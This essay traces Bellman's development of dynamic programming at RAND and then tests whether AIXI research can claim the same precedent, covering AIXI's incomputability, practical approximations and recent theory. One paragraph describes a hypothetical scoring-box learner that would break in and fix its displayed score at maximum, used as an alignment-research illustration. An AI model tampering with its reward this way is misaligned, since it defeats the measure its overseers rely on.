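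Bellman's memories of numerical work are partly at odds with what he wrote at the time. He recalls that mathematicians of his generation saw numerical solution as "the last resort of an incompetent mathematician". According to Kushner, the Manhattan Project physicists at Los Alamos, where Bellman spent the end of the war, treated mathematicians as human calculators and asked him to solve some differential equations numerically. He was too proud to do so, and surprised them by finding exact formulas for some of the solutions.

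Bellman writes that computers changed his mind, because before they were freely available "it was not very interesting to conjure up hypothetical algorithms". But he proposed one algorithm after another in his August 1953 paper, before the JOHNNIAC had passed its acceptance test. He also wrote there that "Theories stand or fall, ultimately, upon numbers", a conviction that he presents in his autobiography as the result of later experience. He therefore remembered his view correctly but seems to have dated it too late. Klein notes that Bellman traced his first exposure to an effective numerical method to the summer of 1948, when he met Dantzig.

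Bellman valued numerical answers for more than their usefulness. He thought finding an effective algorithm took far more ability than proving that a solution exists, and he expected the search to lead to interesting problems in pure mathematics. In his autobiography he calls the theory of control with known probabilities "a new part of pure mathematics".

### Colleagues and historians

These accounts disagree on dates and the reason for the name, but their descriptions of the kind of work differ mostly in emphasis. Dreyfus says that Bellman chose "the kind of applied mathematics later to be known as operations research". A memorial tribute from the National Academies Press instead describes him as a leading contributor to modern control theory and systems analysis. Bellman also received the second von Neumann Prize, an award in operations research. The citation, on INFORMS's *Richard Bellman*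 page, singles out his leadership in "the mathematical theory of multi-stage decision processes" and also credits him with seeing its applications and the computational issues.

Dreyfus's label does not show whether the work was practical, because the meaning of "operations research" had changed. In 1951 the National Research Council's committee defined it by its practical goal, but by 2002, when Dreyfus was writing, it was also an academic subject with its own theorems.

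Later control theorists tended to see Bellman as practical. In speeches to the American Automatic Control Council, Elmer Gilbert praised his early attention to numerical problems and his willingness to sacrifice rigor for insight, and Dimitri Bertsekas spoke of Bellman's "vision of wide practical applicability".

Klein goes further than any of them and argues that the Air Force's needs shaped the mathematics itself. The Air Force wanted rules of action, which encouraged Bellman to look for policies. The limits of early computers favoured step-by-step approximations. She also explains that there was still room for abstract work because the Cold War allowed more time than the Second World War, when mathematicians had worked on specific problems, such as how to turn a particular gun sight. The military could therefore pay for projects as broad as a science of multistage decisions. Dantzig said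 that the Air Force took eight years to make full use of linear programming. The more than 300 RAND documents that Bellman wrote between 1948 and 1967 include papers on biology and game theory.

Klein's argument best explains the choice of problems and the later work on computation. It explains less well why Bellman focused on policies. He gave a mathematical reason, which was his surprise that the gold-mining rule was easier to find than its value. The Air Force's preference may have reinforced his interest, but he does not mention it. The limits of computers also do not explain his proofs that infinite processes have solutions. Klein can attribute those proofs to the freedom RAND allowed, but an account that includes both pressure from the client and freedom from it is hard to test.

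The historian David Jardini, whose work Klein draws on, describes changes at RAND that gave its mathematicians more distance from their client, the Air Force. In 1947 RAND had six sections, on subjects such as rockets and military worth, that contributed to joint studies for the Air Force. After becoming independent in 1948, RAND reorganized into departments like those of a university. Its work gradually shifted from joint studies toward the departments' own projects, and the Air Force's criticism of the studies sped up the shift. Bellman's move from a bombing problem in 1951 to a general theory in 1952 fits this pattern, but that doesn't prove the reorganization caused his move.

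Two other histories suggest that "theory or practice" is too simple a way to describe RAND as a whole. In *Rational Action* (2015), William Thomas distinguishes researchers who tried to improve policy directly from those who asked what makes one decision more rational than another. RAND employed both. Paul Erickson's *The World the Game Theorists Made* (2015) describes how game theory gave military strategists and social scientists a flexible common language. Klein similarly sees dynamic programming as a disciplined way of setting up problems. People can use it this way without computing an optimal policy.

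Klein also follows the method into economics, where economists came to use it to explain behavior rather than to give advice. As late as 1960, the economist Dale Jorgenson had seen no evidence that a model in which investment maximizes some total could explain how any real economy worked. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1971), the economists Robert Lucas and Edward Prescott assumed that firms plan their investments optimally when demand is random, and used Bellman's method to work out how an industry's prices and investment would change over time. Lucas said he learned at the Carnegie Institute of Technology to ask how people should decide, even when he wanted to explain what they actually do.

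## The argument from precedent and the case of AIXI

Researchers who study ideal agents could cite Bellman in their own defense. The argument would go like this:

1. Some idealized theories that offered no practical algorithm later guided practice.
2. Dynamic programming was one of those theories.
3. AIXI is like dynamic programming in the ways that matter.
4. Work on AIXI may therefore pay off in a similar way.

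This argument is a reconstruction. Soares (2015), in *MIRI's Approach*, makes a similar but more general argument for the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a center of agent foundations research. The post cites as precedents Alan Turing and Alonzo Church on computation, Andrey Kolmogorov on probability and Claude Shannon on chess, but it does not mention Bellman.

### Solving a problem in principle first

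Soares divides the open problems of AI into two groups. In the first, researchers know what program would solve the problem on an unlimited computer and lack only a practical version. In the second, they would not know what program to write even for a computer the size of Jupiter. Soares's example of the second group is a program that makes as much diamond as possible. It would need a model of the world in which it could find the carbon atoms, and nobody knew how to write such a model. MIRI concentrated on problems in the second group.

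Soares counts AIXI among the solutions in principle, as a brute-force answer to any reinforcement learning problem. That is a little generous, because AIXI itself is incomputable. The version Soares describes tests only programs up to a certain complexity. A large enough computer could carry out that search if the programs' running time were also limited.

Chess is the standard example of unbounded analysis. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, must contain a person. He was right, but one of his reasons was wrong. He thought no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the last and a chess move does not. In a 1950 paper, Shannon explained how a machine could play perfectly. It would list every legal move, every reply and so on to the end of every possible game, then work backwards from the results.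 The tree of moves is finite because a game is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.

Shannon put the number of lines of play in chess at about 10¹²⁰. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need more than 10¹⁰³ years. In the same paper, he therefore proposed that a real machine look a few moves ahead and score the resulting positions, for instance by counting pieces. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 47 years later, using several further ideas such as alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines of play that cannot affect the decision. If one move guarantees a draw, and the opponent has a winning reply to another, the program need not examine the other replies to that second move.

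Soares argues that someone in Poe's position, with no idea of a game tree, was not ready to write even a bad chess program. Nobody has to run the ideal algorithm for its concepts to be useful. Soares adds that DeepMind's founders named the completion of Shane Legg's thesis, which built on AIXI, as one of four signs that the time was right to work on general AI. This suggests that the theory gave them confidence, but does not show that they took their methods from it, and Soares also writes that "DeepMind is not trying to implement AIXI".

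These precedents are all successes, and a fair test would also count the idealized theories that led nowhere. Critics dispute some of the successes too. One critic noted that Charles Babbage had designed a general computing machine nearly a century before Turing's work, and that companies had sold special-purpose calculating machines for decades.

Soares and a commenter, Jacob Cannell, disagreed about a more recent case, the expert systems of the 1970s, which reasoned from large collections of hand-written rules. Soares argued that their designers could have declared the problem too messy for theory, and would have been wrong, because Judea Pearl and others then found a general way to represent uncertain knowledge. Cannell replied that Pearl's models had replaced expert systems in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that in most others the hand-written rules survived until neural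 networks replaced them.

Chess is still a good example of an impractical solution that clarified a problem. But the person who found the solution proposed a practical approximation in the same paper, so nobody else had to connect it to practice later.

### Did dynamic programming lack an algorithm?

Dynamic programming is an awkward example of an idealized theory because its history is tied to practical problems. Massé had reservoirs to manage, the Navy had to pay for its stocks, and the gold mines in Bellman's problem stood for bombing targets. For a problem with finitely many stages, the functional equation is itself an algorithm. Bellman had numerical results by the summer of 1953, whereas exhaustive search was useless for chess in 1950.

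A defender of the argument can reply that later AI researchers took from RAND only the general equation, which Bellman had separated from any particular use.

In 1989 Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that estimates Q(s, a), the total return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Bellman's equation calculates this return by averaging over the possible next states, but the learner does not know their probabilities. Instead, it acts and then moves its estimate part of the way towards the reward it received plus the best current estimate for the state it reached. Suppose the owner of a machine estimates that running it hard is worth 20, and then earns 10 and finds the machine worn. If the best estimate for a worn machine is 12, and each week counts for 10% less than the one before, the new evidence gives a value of 10 + 0.9 ×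 12 = 20.8. Moving a tenth of the way towards it raises the estimate to 20.08. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, notes that Q-learning eventually learns a Markov decision process, though methods of this kind typically need to visit every state many times. A version that used a neural network to estimate Q reached 75% of a human tester's score on 29 of 49 Atari video games.

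The reply is right about what survived, since Q-learning uses nothing from the work on bombers or spare parts and relies on the endless process that Bellman called fictitious. But Bellman's successive approximation was already a working procedure for small problems, and Watkins removed one of its requirements, that the user know the probabilities. This history supports the claim that a general equation can matter more than the applications that prompted it. It gives much less support to the claim that a theory can guide practice without an algorithm, because dynamic programming had one from the start.

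### What AIXI calculates

At each step AIXI takes an action a and receives a *percept* e, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward r. The *history* h is the whole record of actions and percepts so far. If the agent has a fixed lifetime that ends at step m, its next action at step t is the a_t that gives the largest value of

Σ_{e_t} max_{a_{t+1}} Σ_{e_{t+1}} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (r_t + … + r_m) ξ(e_t … e_m | h, a_t … a_m).

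Each "max" stands for a choice by the agent, and each Σ for an average over what the environment might do next. Choices and averages alternate as they do in the inspection of shells or the slot-machine problem. The bracket contains the total reward along one possible future, and ξ gives the probability of that future. The second half of AIXI's name comes from this Greek letter, xi.

The learning takes place inside ξ, which is a weighted average over environments:

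ξ(percepts | actions) = Σ_ν w_ν ν(percepts | actions).

Here ν is one hypothesis about how the environment responds to actions, and w_ν is its weight before the agent has seen anything. Hutter's list of hypotheses includes every computable environment, as well as those whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below, with guesses that never go down. The weights follow a rule Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, which gives simpler environments more weight. Each extra bit in the shortest program for an environment roughly halves its weight. Conditioning on the history h then applies Bayes' rule, so hypotheses that predicted the past badly lose weight.

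A made-up example with only two hypotheses shows how the parts work together. An agent can press one of two buttons. The left button always gives a reward of 0.5. According to a 10-bit program, the right button always gives a reward of 0, and according to an 11-bit program, it always gives 1. The longer program has half the weight of the shorter one, so the agent initially assigns a probability of one third to the right button being better. Pressing the right button once reveals which program is correct.

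| Presses left | Expected total, left first | Expected total, right first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.67 |

With three presses left, the agent should try the right button. One time in three it will earn 3, and otherwise it will lose 0.5 on the first press and go back to the left button.

This is an adaptive control problem of the kind Bellman and Kalaba described in 1959. AIXI makes the list of hypotheses infinite. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) accordingly trace AIXI's theory of decisions to John von Neumann, Oskar Morgenstern and Bellman, and its theory of learning to Solomonoff.

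AIXI uses Bellman's equation but loses most of the reduction in computation that made the equation useful. Dynamic programming reduces work when many histories lead to the same state, because one table entry then covers them all. AIXI's environment may depend on anything that has ever happened, so its state is the entire history, and no history occurs twice. Suppose a process has ten stages, two choices at each stage and two possible outcomes of each choice. If the system has fifty states, the planner needs to evaluate at most 1,000 combinations of stage, state and choice. If the state is the whole history, there are about 700,000 combinations, and every further stage multiplies the number by four.

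### How incomputable AIXI is

Leike and Hutter prove that no version of AIXI is computable, using an argument much like the one for the halting problem. Suppose a program could calculate AIXI's actions. Somebody could then write an environment that runs this program at every step and gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what the program calculates. From the first time the agent does anything else, the environment gives a reward of 1 at every step. This environment is computable, so it is one of AIXI's hypotheses and has some positive weight w. As the zeros accumulate, the reward per step that AIXI expects from following the program eventually falls below w. But the expected reward per step from doing something else is at least w, because this environment would then give a reward of 1 at every step and still has at least weight w. AIXI would therefore do something else, which contradicts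 the assumption that the program calculated its actions.

Leike and Hutter think any ideal of a perfect agent must at least be limit computable, meaning that a program's guesses converge on the right answer. They write that an ideal without this property would be "useless to guide practical research". Whether AIXI meets this standard depends on how one defines the agent and how exact its choices must be.

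Ties cause one difficulty. With two presses left in the example above, both buttons are worth exactly 1. A program that only approximates these values might get 0.99 and 1.01, then 0.999 and 1.001, and no finite number of such steps would establish whether they are equal. This is a problem for an agent that must follow a fixed rule for breaking ties, but not for one that accepts any action within some small amount ε of the best.

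Hutter's original definition of AIXI for an endless process causes another problem. Some of AIXI's hypotheses describe environments that may stop producing percepts, but the original formula counts only rewards in futures that go on forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment stops, and another gives a reward of 0.01, after which the environment continues forever with no further reward. The original formula selects the second action. Leike and Hutter replace it with a recursive formula that counts every reward the agent receives and is closer in form to Bellman's equation.

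| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Already knows its environment, which is computable | Limit computable | Computable |
| AIXI with a fixed lifetime | Incomputable; no limit-computable method known | Limit computable |
| AIXI without a fixed lifetime, recursive formula | Incomputable; no limit-computable method known | Limit computable |
| AIXI without a fixed lifetime, original formula | Not limit computable in some cases | Not limit computable in some cases |

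The definition of AIXI doesn't specify which universal computer is used to measure program length, and the "cases" are different choices of that computer. For some choices, the approximately optimal versions in the middle rows are at least as hard to compute as the halting problem. For some choices, the version in the last row is at least as hard to compute as whether a program halts on every input. No computer can solve that problem, even if it can keep revising its guesses.

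An agent that knows its environment has a planning problem like Bellman's, which a computer can solve to any accuracy, given enough time. AIXI is incomputable because it must weigh all the environments it might be in.

### Four problems compared

These results make it possible to compare AIXI with the problems that Bellman and Shannon faced.

| Problem | Does an algorithm exist? | Could anyone run it at the time? | Can anyone solve a smaller case exactly? |
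|---|---|---|---|
| Markov decision process with a few states | Yes | Yes, even by hand | Yes |
| Perfect chess | Yes | No, and nobody can now | Yes, such as endings with few pieces |
| Bellman's adaptive control, with a fixed number of plays on slot machines | Yes | Only for small cases | Yes, such as two plays |
| AIXI | No | No | Only with a restricted set of hypotheses |

The last column matters most for the argument from precedent. A chess ending with four pieces is still chess, and a program that solves it by working backwards from checkmate uses the method that would solve the whole game. A slot-machine problem with two plays is a small version of one with a hundred. In each case people could check the theory on a small problem, see what made larger ones hard to compute, and look for a remedy, as Bellman and Dreyfus did for years.

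Shortening AIXI's lifetime or giving it fewer actions does not shrink the problem in the same way, because ξ still covers infinitely many hypotheses. An exact answer requires replacing them with a restricted set, such as a finite list of programs that always respond. The result is a problem in Bellman's adaptive control, without the feature that distinguished AIXI.

### Can practice approach AIXI as a limit?

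The natural reply is that ideals are meant to be approached. Leike shows that the tolerance ε can shrink towards zero at any computable rate as the agent acts, while the agent remains limit computable. Bellman's endless process was also an ideal that he approached by successive approximation.

The two kinds of approach differ in what the user can know about the remaining error. For Bellman's company with two activities, each round of calculation reduced the error by at least 30%, so a planner could decide in advance how many rounds to run. No general guarantee of this kind is possible for AIXI. If a program could calculate the error in its current guess, it could stop when the error was below ε, and approximately optimal AIXI would be computable. Leike and Hutter's result rules this out for some choices of universal computer.

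Researchers have nevertheless built programs modeled on AIXI. In 2011 Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues replaced two parts of the formula. They used a large but restricted family of models, which predict the next percept from the most recent ones, in place of all programs. They also sampled possible futures at random, spending more time on the promising ones, rather than searching every future. The same program learned to play several small games, including tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker and a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only part of the maze. Leike and Hutter described applications like these as impressive. A critic of MIRI's methods replied that the approach would not scale to problems of real-world complexity or to useful planning horizons.

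Veness and colleagues learned from AIXI which two parts an agent needed and how to join them. They took the parts themselves from elsewhere, the family of models from data compression and the sampled search from programs that play the board game Go. This is some evidence that an incomputable ideal can guide a design. But AIXI influenced their agent much less than Bellman's equation influenced Q-learning, which uses the equation itself at every step.

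### Is AIXI the right ideal?

Approaching an ideal is useful only if the ideal is good. In a Markov decision process with known returns and probabilities, the value function determines what is best. AIXI's behavior, however, depends on the universal computer used to weight its hypotheses, and Leike shows that a bad choice of computer can ruin the agent's performance.

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly. Some fixed policy gets every third bit right, so it averages one third, while random guessing would average one half. Leike constructs a "dogmatic" set of weights under which AIXI believes that any departure from this policy will probably lead to zero reward forever. AIXI therefore always follows the policy and never discovers that the belief is false.

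For pure prediction, the choice of universal computer changes the number of mistakes by only a constant, because the predictor receives the same evidence whatever it believes. An agent's actions, however, affect what it observes, so it can avoid evidence that would correct its beliefs. Leike concludes that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, dependent on its initial weights, and that no nontrivial, objective proof of its optimality remains.

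*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that extra exploration can ease the problem. One remedy is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true. But exploration is dangerous when mistakes are irreversible. Suppose that in one environment the left door leads to a reward of 1 forever and the right door to 0 forever, and in another the rewards are reversed. No policy does well in both. An agent that must eventually learn to act optimally in every environment has to try every door, even if it cannot go back.

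Cole Wyeth, who studies AIXI and is sympathetic to it, considers Markov decision processes less elegant and much more limited than AIXI, but thinks they have probably been far more useful. Their assumption that only the present state matters is exactly true of many interesting tasks, such as video games, and it permits practical algorithms. Wyeth allows that the balance of usefulness may be changing as AI becomes more general.

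*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), a research program that starts from AIXI, describes the tradeoff in restricting an agent's hypotheses to Markov decision processes with few states. An algorithm can then approach the best possible performance in a reasonable time, but the hypotheses must exclude irreversible mistakes, usually express no preference for simple explanations, and are too limited to describe the real world. If irreversible mistakes are possible, approximating the best policy is computationally hard even with a small number of hypotheses.

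Wyeth proposes three tests of whether a theory of intelligence is likely to be useful. Arbitrary choices in its definition should make little difference. Experience should be able to fill in whatever the theory leaves unspecified. The theory should also have a smooth version that a computer can improve by small adjustments, since that is how nearly all modern machine learning works. Wyeth judges AIXI somewhat weaker on all three than Solomonoff's theory of prediction, but sees possible remedies, such as a long record of past interactions, which might overcome bad initial weights.

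Bellman's equation does well on the same tests. It doesn't require choosing a universal computer, Q-learning uses experience in place of the missing probabilities, and a neural network can represent the value function and improve it gradually. None of this was apparent in 1957, so AIXI's present weaknesses do not prove that it will stay impractical. But Bellman's equation already gave correct answers to small problems in 1957, so later researchers had a working method to extend.

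Another critic wrote that agent foundations had persistently failed to connect ideal agents to real ones, which made them doubt that the ideal models were relevant. A defender replied that if large language models approximate Solomonoff's ideal predictor, they should be able to predict the output of randomly chosen programs reasonably well without special training, and apparently they can. The defender also cited work by Peter Bloem in which first training a model on a similar task made it better at predicting text, but called the evidence "very loose". These results concern only prediction, so they do not test AIXI's distinctive claim, which is about how to combine prediction with planning.

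AIXI has also been useful to alignment researchers without being approximated. Because its definition is complete, they can work out what such an agent would do. Soares imagines a box that presents questions and displays a score for each answer. If nothing can damage the box, a brute-force learner will become very good at answering. If the box can be opened, the highest-scoring plan very likely involves breaking in and fixing the display at its maximum. Researchers could describe this failure precisely without building anything. This use has no precedent in dynamic programming, but the argument does not depend on one.

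### Work on AIXI in 2025 and 2026

Much recent theory addresses a different defect. AIXI sits outside its environment and exchanges messages with it, like somebody playing a video game. A real program runs on a computer that is part of the world, and the world can change the program. Wyeth gives the example of a robot cleaning up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI plans its actions but does not predict them, so it would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly.

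One proposed remedy is for the agent to predict its own actions along with everything else. But AIXI is more powerful than any of its hypotheses, so none of them describes AIXI. Theorists solve this problem with a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will probably output, even when those programs consult the oracle. To avoid paradoxes, it answers some questions at random.

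Leike's thesis includes a version of the oracle that is limit-computable, meaning that an algorithm's successive approximations converge to it. The thesis uses this version to show that agents can learn to predict one another, which they need to do when they share a world.

Wyeth's own attempt shows how hard the repairs are. In a July 2025 post, he proposed an agent that predicts its own behavior and plans only one step ahead. His main theorem stated that the agent would act almost optimally if it almost trusted its future self. A later note marks the theorem as broken, because the agent can underestimate actions it does not take. In a related example from the post, a strong swimmer wants to reach another island but is not certain of choosing to swim after jumping in, so never jumps and never finds out. Wyeth also wrote that he no longer expected the theory of AIXI to deal directly with limited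 computing power, though the study of its approximations might.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI from rewards to more general goals. It proves that an optimal policy exists for any continuous measure of how good a history is, and works out how incomputable the resulting agents are. It also examines the consequences of having the agent treat the chance that its percepts will stop as a chance of death. These results describe the ideal but do not supply a program.

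Approximating AIXI in practice remains an open problem. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) calls it a key area of interest because AIXI is incomputable. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Hutter, Legg and Wyeth, treats universal AI, the theory built around AIXI, as the endpoint of machine intelligence. It calls this endpoint theoretically well understood and uses it as a formal basis for discussing how AI might progress beyond human level.

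The closest recent link between AIXI and working methods is Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI. Earlier ideal agents, including AIXI, all learned a model of the environment and planned with it, whereas most practical reinforcement learning follows Watkins in estimating the value of actions directly. AIQI also estimates these values directly, in environments as general as AIXI's. It predicts its future reward for each available action using a weighted mixture of possible predictors. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction and occasionally takes one at random.

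Kim and Lee prove that, with suitable settings, the gap between AIQI's expected reward and the best attainable from its current position eventually stays below any chosen ε. No deterministic agent, including AIXI, can meet this standard when ε is less than a quarter. The proof assumes that the mixture contains a correct predictor of AIQI's future rewards, which depend on AIQI's own behavior. A reflective oracle can satisfy that condition. They also ran experiments with a computable approximation, but the proof does not cover a program whose mixture lacks the correct predictor.
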